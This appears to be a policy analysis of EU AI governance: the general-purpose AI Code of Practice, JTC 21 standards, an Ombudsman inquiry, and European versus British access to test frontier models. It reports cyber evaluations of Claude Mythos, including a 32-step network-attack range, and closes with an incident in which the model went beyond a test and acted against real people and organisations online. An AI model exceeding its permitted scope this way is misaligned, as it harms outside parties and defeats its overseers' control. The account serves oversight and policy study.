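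Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which invited developers to dedicated workshops on top of the open meetings. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers, which was true by headcount.

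A better defence than the spokesperson's is that developers have to carry out the Code and hold most of the knowledge about what is feasible. Rules written without them might well have required tests that don't work. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

This is a good reason to question developers at length, but not to keep their answers from other experts. An independent evaluator who read in the minutes that a certain test "takes six months" could have replied that her team does it in three weeks. Minutes with names and trade secrets removed would have given the chairs an easy way to check what companies told them.

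Developers also had influence unrelated to their knowledge, because the Code is voluntary and some in the EU measured its success by how many large companies signed. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would therefore give companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, since it could make the Code generally valid even if no company signed.

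When a developer at a workshop objects, for example by saying that a test is impossible, the regulator can't easily tell whether the developer is reporting a technical problem or bargaining. Chatham House rules make it harder for outsiders to help the regulator tell the difference.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The discussions continued after publication in a taskforce that the signatories set up to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model with systemic risk. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

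The Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026. On 27 March it discussed harmful manipulation, along with pooled forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. Manipulation is harder to test than hacking. Testers can see whether a model has broken into a computer, but to test for manipulation they have to find out whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and whether the model's arguments were the reason. If companies compare methods, the AI Office can quickly learn what each of them does, but it may also end up with a single shared method whose flaws no participant has a reason to look for.

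The fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered usage data, which CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes as a complement to tests done before release. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model gives attackers little help, but account monitoring later finds dozens of people using the model to write working attacks. That finding should prompt a review of the test results, though the developer holds the usage data.

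The July meeting also covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks. These clauses let a developer change its approach if a competitor releases a capable and possibly unsafe model, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little danger. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The AI Office had good reason to be strict. If company A relaxes its safeguards because company B has released a risky model, B can later cite A's decision to justify relaxing its own, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. To justify its decision, A would also have to show that B's model has the same dangerous capability and that B's safeguards are weak, usually without access to B's internal tests. The AI Office is better placed than A to judge this because it can demand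 information from both companies.

### What pooled forecasts could tell a regulator

The forecasts discussed in March build on a duty from the first draft, which required developers to give "best effort estimates" of when they would build a model that triggers their own risk indicators. In the final chapter, each signatory estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. It can give this estimate as a range of dates or as probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take into account estimates produced jointly with other developers, but the Code does not prescribe a method for combining them.

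Suppose five developers want to forecast when a model will be able to take over a well-defended power company's network without human help. They first have to agree on that description, because each company defines its own risk tiers and averaging forecasts of five different events would be meaningless. Each developer then gives a neutral collector its estimate of the probability that it will have such a model by the end of 2027, along with its reasons, such as its planned computing power and how fast its models' test scores have been rising. The collector shares only the combined result, because companies don't want rivals to see their schedules and EU competition law restricts the exchange of such plans.

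The five answers are 60%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%, with an average of 28% and a median of 20%. A reader could take either figure to mean that the danger is probably some way off.

But the AI Office has to be ready when the *first* company gets there. If the 60% forecast is sound, the chance that at least one company does so is at least 60%. If the five outcomes were independent, it would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 84%. They are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and chips, and a breakthrough at one tends to spread. The true figure is probably between 60% and 84%, two to three times the average.

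The collector could avoid this problem by asking all five when *any* company will have such a model. The answers would then concern the same event, and averaging them would make sense. Using the median, as forecasters often do to ignore extreme answers, would still be risky because the company with the extreme answer may be the one with a promising model already in training.

If the AI Office sees only the combined figure, it can check very little. With the individual answers it could do more:

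- It could ask a company whose forecast is far below the others' to explain the difference.
- It could compare the stated assumptions with documents it has the power to request, such as plans for computing power.
- It could look at the same company's forecasts over time, and ask what changed when a date moved.
- It could score old forecasts once the date has passed.

A common score is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect. If the company that said 10% builds such a model by the end of 2027, it scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, while the company that said 60% would score 0.16 for the same result. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the AI Office would need many questions before it could call a company's forecasts unreliable. It would also need someone other than the company to judge the outcomes, because a company that forecast 10% may appear to confirm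 its forecast if it runs a weak test on its own model.

Companies have reason to give a date that is too late, which puts off the cost of stronger safeguards, or too early, which may impress investors. Pooling their dates offsets some of this bias, but not any bias that all the companies share.

Even rough forecasts would help the AI Office plan. If a tier's safeguards take nine months to build and a company might reach that tier in six, the office has grounds to ask about the safeguards now. It could also start looking for testers with the right skills before it needs them, which matters because it has so few of its own.

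### Effects on the state of the art

The chairs based the first draft of the Code partly on a review of existing best practices and partly on what developers had said at the October workshop, so comparing later drafts won't show everything the companies contributed. In the second draft, one consideration for listing a risk was "established practice", meaning that a developer, scientist or someone else had already shown how to assess at least part of the risk.

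Although the Code started from existing practice, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. This is consistent with the earlier finding that at least five companies had documents matching most measures in a draft, because the more careful companies had written down most of the ideas while many others weren't carrying them out. The Code's minimum is therefore likely to be what the careful companies had already promised, which would still require real changes from the rest.

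The wording also became stricter. The first draft called for "best-in-class" evaluations and elicitation, meaning the best of the existing methods. The final Code calls for the state of the art, which it sets above what developers accept among themselves.

Companies most resisted duties that were expensive or new. Microsoft argued that committing to a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage better ones, such as automated testing. Google said that performance indicators, which the second draft attached to each measure, would distract from real safety work. The chairs dropped the indicators in the third draft and tightened the reporting duties instead. Twelve digital industry associations still found the reporting too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They only partly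 succeeded, since updates every six months remain the general rule for a company's most capable models.

Some of these objections were reasonable. A quota of hours measures effort but gives little indication of what the testers found. In the third draft, the chairs accepted the general point that if a developer can show a less burdensome method is at least as safe, others should recognise it as an advance in the state of the art. Cheaper methods will have plenty of supporters under this principle because every company gains from them. A more expensive test that finds more will have fewer, so someone outside the companies usually has to propose it, and that person needs to know what the companies currently do.

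The final Code limits what outside researchers can learn about companies' tests. The first draft would have had developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. Google called the second draft's transparency rules excessive. Under the final Code, as CSET explains, companies publish only summaries, and only when a model may pose more risk than those already on the market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office gets the full documents, but academics may never learn that a company is using a worse test than theirs.

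The AI Office can also look to other safety-critical industries for standards, as the European Commission did in its October 2026 report on responsibility inside companies. The report separates four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. Banks and airlines have decades of experience with such responsibilities but none with testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, so the AI Office needs methods for that from testers independent of the companies that build the models.

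## The standards committee: CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

The Code of Practice is a stopgap until a harmonised standard replaces it. JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is the body most likely to write that standard. So far its work for the Act has concerned kinds of AI that the Code does not cover. But its record shows how well the EU's usual way of turning law into technical detail works for AI, and how much of that work a regulator can follow.

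### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EU product laws leave most technical detail to standards bodies. Since 1985, legislators have put only "essential requirements" in the laws, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A law might require that toys not catch fire easily, and a standard would specify the flame test.

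The AI Act applies this method to fundamental rights, apparently for the first time, according to researchers cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. A laboratory can measure how fast a toy burns, but deciding how much bias is acceptable in hiring software is partly political.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. Experts who want to work on the standards apply through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on the country's position. JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, and the experts in them speak for themselves and their employers rather than for their country. They work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained objections on important points.

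A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and if the text passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission checks it against the request and the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

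One standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has been through all of this. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The later dates in the table come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

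| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | A JTC 21 working group | Started more than a year late |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | Began 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | Commission | In effect from 14 October 2026 |

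Citation gives companies that follow the standard a "presumption of conformity". Public authorities then have the burden of disproving compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Without a standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to persuade the authorities that its own quality procedures satisfy Article 17 of the Act. With EN 18286, it can show that it followed the relevant clauses, which an annex matches to the Act's requirements, and an authority that still has doubts must prove what is wrong. This presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. It does not extend to human oversight, which needs a separate standard.

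### What the standards leave out

The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission listed the relevant articles of the Act as 10 to 15, 17 and 43, though its 2025 request also cites Article 9, on risk management. These articles all concern high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as education, employment and critical infrastructure.

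None of these articles addresses whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a nerve agent. The cybersecurity standard is about protecting an AI system from attackers, but the AI Office needs to know whether a model can help attack other systems.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by then. The Commission refers developers to the Code, which gives no presumption of conformity.

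This partly suits the AI Office. A developer that signed the Code still has to justify its choice of tests. If a cited standard prescribed the tests, the office would have to prove that a developer was breaking the law despite having run them.

The standards that the Commission did request are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as exceptional and temporary. The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote,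 and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

At least one draft will probably miss this deadline too. The cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its publication date as 12 January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The first number overstates the committee's progress, because it includes documents on subjects such as environmentally sustainable AI and the skills of professional AI ethicists. By October, only EN 18286 gave companies a presumption of conformity under the Act.

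The delay led to a change in the law. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, names late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the work, but they had no proof. The new subject, the changing law and the need for consensus could explain most of the delay.

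The rules for general-purpose models avoided this problem because the Act allowed a Code to take the place of a standard. If the Commission had waited for JTC 21, the AI Office might well have had nothing to enforce in August 2026.

### Two counts of who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so both available counts depend on what members say about themselves.

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee, most by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned it and a few from sources such as conference profiles. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

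In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission initially acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that more than 200 experts were registered.

By February 2026 the Commission was describing JTC 21's membership differently. It told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave neither a breakdown nor a response rate.

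Consultants could explain much of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry because they don't have to reveal their clients. A Deloitte employee presumably wouldn't choose "independent" on a questionnaire, but a self-employed consultant easily might. In Corporate Europe Observatory's data, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the non-industry total would have been 72, a majority.

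The two counts also covered different people. If the committee had 200 members and all 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list belonged to it, the list missed 57. Industry's share, consultants included, would be 68% if all 57 worked for industry and 39% if none did. Consultants have more reason than most to advertise their membership online, though the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who does. People who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The membership may also have changed, because the Commission had been urging national authorities to join.

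The Commission's January 2025 admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission later said that it held no official statistics and that the membership list does not show who employs the experts. It must have based the admission on something else, perhaps its officials' impressions from meetings.

### Who has influence on the text

Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A large company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert recalled an apparent consensus among people from seven countries, who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

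National bodies hold the votes, but the questionnaire covered only JTC 21's working groups. The few national committees that publish their membership lean towards industry. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part in European standards work, two of 89 came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but they could also help shape it.

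EU law provides some counterweight by giving four organisations the right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They have no vote, but they receive EU funding. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, gets an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work on all subjects, not only AI. It leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the drafting, where a persistent expert can delay a consensus.

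All of these participants face confidentiality rules. CEN and CENELEC do not let working documents leave the organisations involved, and one non-profit expert said it took nine months to get access. The trade union confederation ETUC helps to produce a newsletter so that outsiders can follow the work, but *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) tells readers who want details of a draft to ask their national body.

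### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write AI rules in secret. It wanted the Commission to disclose who employs the experts, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and sent the Commission 13 questions. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cited a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations develop them. The Commission had earlier said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, and Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

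According to the Commission's answers, seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, but they have no record of whom the other participants work for. Five of the seven belong to the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not vote or draft. The committee's online platform shows them only which national body appointed each expert. If an expert from Ireland and one from Poland object to the same clause, the officials cannot tell from the record whether both work for the same company.

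The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that sell AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair argument against excluding those companies, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, since an engineer from Microsoft could name her employer and still help with the drafting.

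The Commission replied that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which relies partly on selling standards. It added that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 judgment therefore gives the public no right to see drafts or minutes.

In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

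The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed the importance of transparency, encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her suggestions are not binding, so their effect will depend largely on whether the Commission presses CEN and CENELEC to act on them.

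### How the Commission rejected an international standard

Knowing who wrote a standard matters less if the regulator can judge its content. For earlier laws, the Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards. The firm's staff also sit on JTC 21, and the Commission confirmed that it would not use the firm for the AI standards. It decided to have its own staff review them.

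In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including some from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They checked, among other things, whether the wording left room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

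The Commission also assessed whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could be used for Article 17. The standard, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt it. The companies' interest was understandable, since following one set of procedures in every market is cheaper than following two. They also knew the text, which a Microsoft employee had edited.

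The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its management system has a different purpose and because it deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a fault in hiring software causes it to reject 300 qualified applicants a year. Fixing the fault would cost the company €400,000, while it expects complaints to cost €50,000 if it does nothing. If risk means risk to the company, leaving the fault alone is defensible. Under the AI Act, the main harm is to the 300 applicants, and the company's €350,000 saving cannot offset it.

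JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping the parts that fitted and departing from the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

The Commission could reject an answer that large companies favoured because it could check that answer against the text of the Act, which did not come from those companies. Its officials had to read two documents closely and notice that the same word meant different things in each, but they did not have to test anything. Judging whether a cyber evaluation has brought out a model's full ability is harder, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art tests without describing one. The ISO decision is therefore good evidence of the Commission's legal skill but much weaker evidence that it can judge tests for dangerous capabilities.

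A final review also can't correct everything. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's published work plan closely resembled international ones, and six out of seven of the editors it named for the international texts came from companies. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and it told the Ombudsman that it would then reconsider writing "common specifications" of its own. But refusal would leave companies without a standard for even longer, so the later a problem is found, the more pressure officials will feel to accept the text.

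### What consensus does to the state of the art

A standard written by consensus mostly records what its participants already accept. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as drafting material, and that those who already have one "can set the frame". Under the Code's definitions, such a standard would be best practice rather than the state of the art, though it could still meet the more cautious definition of the state of the art in the Commission's request to the standards bodies.

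Agreement among many practitioners has value because a requirement that engineers from dozens of organisations have accepted is probably clear enough to follow, including for small companies that could not have worked it out alone.

However, people who disagree about results can often agree on procedures. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on process rather than a specific outcome, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. A standard on dangerous capabilities might require a developer to write a procedure for choosing its tests, record its elicitation methods, and review both every year. The developer in the earlier hypothetical, which tested its model only by prompting, could have met all three requirements.

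The process is also slow. Almost 41 months passed between the Commission's request in May 2023 and the first citation in October 2026. If the Commission requested a standard on general-purpose models in December 2026 and the work took as long, the citation would come in about May 2030. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months just to go from public enquiry to citation. In that time, a signatory of the Code would normally update the report on its most capable model about twice.

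JTC 21 could probably work faster the second time, because the Commission sent its first request before the AI Act was final and the committee lost a year arguing over ISO/IEC 42001. The committee might also skip the formal vote again, but doing so leaves comments made during the enquiry for the next version. This is a bad arrangement for tests. If an outside researcher showed during the enquiry that a proposed test missed most of a model's ability, the committee could publish the test anyway and fix it later.

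Once the Commission had cited that standard in the Official Journal, companies using the weak test would have a presumption of conformity. The AI Office would have to disprove compliance company by company, or the Commission would have to restrict or withdraw the citation. Under the Code, the researcher's finding could count against the test as soon as the AI Office accepted it.

A standard for general-purpose models could avoid some of this by covering only what changes slowly, such as how to document a test, how to report uncertainty and what access to give external evaluators. It could leave the choice of tests to a list that the AI Office updates, like the register Eder and colleagues propose. Keeping that list current would require people who regularly test the newest models themselves.

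## The British tests of Claude Mythos and Europe's wait for access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people who test new models full-time. In April 2026, less than a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release, AISI published an evaluation of it. Unlike Britain, the EU has a law on such models, but an EU body did not start testing any version of Mythos until five months later.

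### How AISI gets access to models

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch.

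AISI has no legal right to access any of these models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the goodwill of developers, and that only legislation could change that. In return, developers get a skilled second opinion before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. A good tester also makes a company's statements more believable. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* cited AISI's results against sceptics who might dismiss Anthropic's warnings as a publicity stunt.

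These incentives are weakest for a company that expects an embarrassing result. It could simply decline, and AISI would have no way to insist.

### What AISI found in April

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, a standard computer security exercise in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". AISI sorts these challenges into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That figure is an average over five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

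Even an expert challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built a "cyber range", a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving near the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

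Ten attempts is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. Attackers do not need a reliable model, because they can try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the remaining attempts.

The Last Ones had no such defenders and no security software, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it to do so and given it network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

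Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks. The warning proved sensible, because *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

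The newer version also solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the older version. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because if the two versions were equally capable, luck alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes nearly one time in five.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Even at a doubling time of 4.7 months, capabilities would more than double in the six months that the Code of Practice generally allows between updates.

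### Europe's five-month wait

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, at first 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's BSI said it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code, but Politico got no answer when it asked whether those talks covered Mythos.

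Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. The Decoder noted, however, that EU guidelines treat even internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Act may therefore have applied sooner than Caroli thought, but the AI Office could not have enforced it before August.

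OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber to the EU in May. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, could not yet say whether the model would go to ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission's digital department, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to it, Regnier avoided the question.

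Political pressure grew that month. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, called in a letter for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the AI Office's powers began in August.

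After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites sources who said ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU body with access.

According to a source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to agree on terms and on a secure way to use the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that they argued for months about the nature and scope of the access. In June, a US export restriction also temporarily cut off foreign users.

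On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview. He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier.

Nothing public shows that the Commission used the AI Office's new powers, which began on 2 August, to get Mythos. Anthropic made its offer in May, when nobody in Brussels could have forced it to, and the American restriction explains part of the delay that followed. The powers may have helped to settle the terms, but the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

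### Which version, and which EU body

ENISA received Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. In the summer, AISI tested a version of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If ENISA's version has these safeguards on, its testers may underestimate the model's abilities.

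Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos only for defensive purposes, which presumably include looking for flaws in European software. The parties have not published the terms that determine whether ENISA could also give test results to the AI Office as evidence against Anthropic.

The AI Office does not appear to have Mythos, since the Commission's statement in September named only ENISA. By contrast, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that OpenAI was sharing its cyber model with the AI Office. The office's known steps with Anthropic concern documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, both companies volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

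### Gaps in Britain's access

Britain's lead over the EU narrowed that same month. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it gave access to comparable US organisations. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has given no public reason.

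Three weeks later the problem also affected OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

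The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Published results within a week of the announcement | No access |
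| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Tested it by July, with cyber safeguards off | Testing it by 10 September, in an undisclosed configuration |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access as of September |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested it before release | Access within about a week |

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, saw the Mythos 5.1 episode as the start of a trend and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex instead wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would have less effect on a model that an American company shares only with American partners, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos at first.

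### Should a regulator have a hazardous model?

Anthropic restricted Mythos because it feared that wider access would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Each additional user adds an account that someone could steal or misuse, and a government agency is an attractive target. When Politico asked how the Commission would protect a model like this, Regnier promised only that it would take the necessary precautions.

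Testing can also go wrong. During the AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of Mythos 5 in July, the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was then normal in its cyber tests but no longer is. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious. If this can happen to the most experienced government testers, it could happen to a new team at ENISA or the AI Office.

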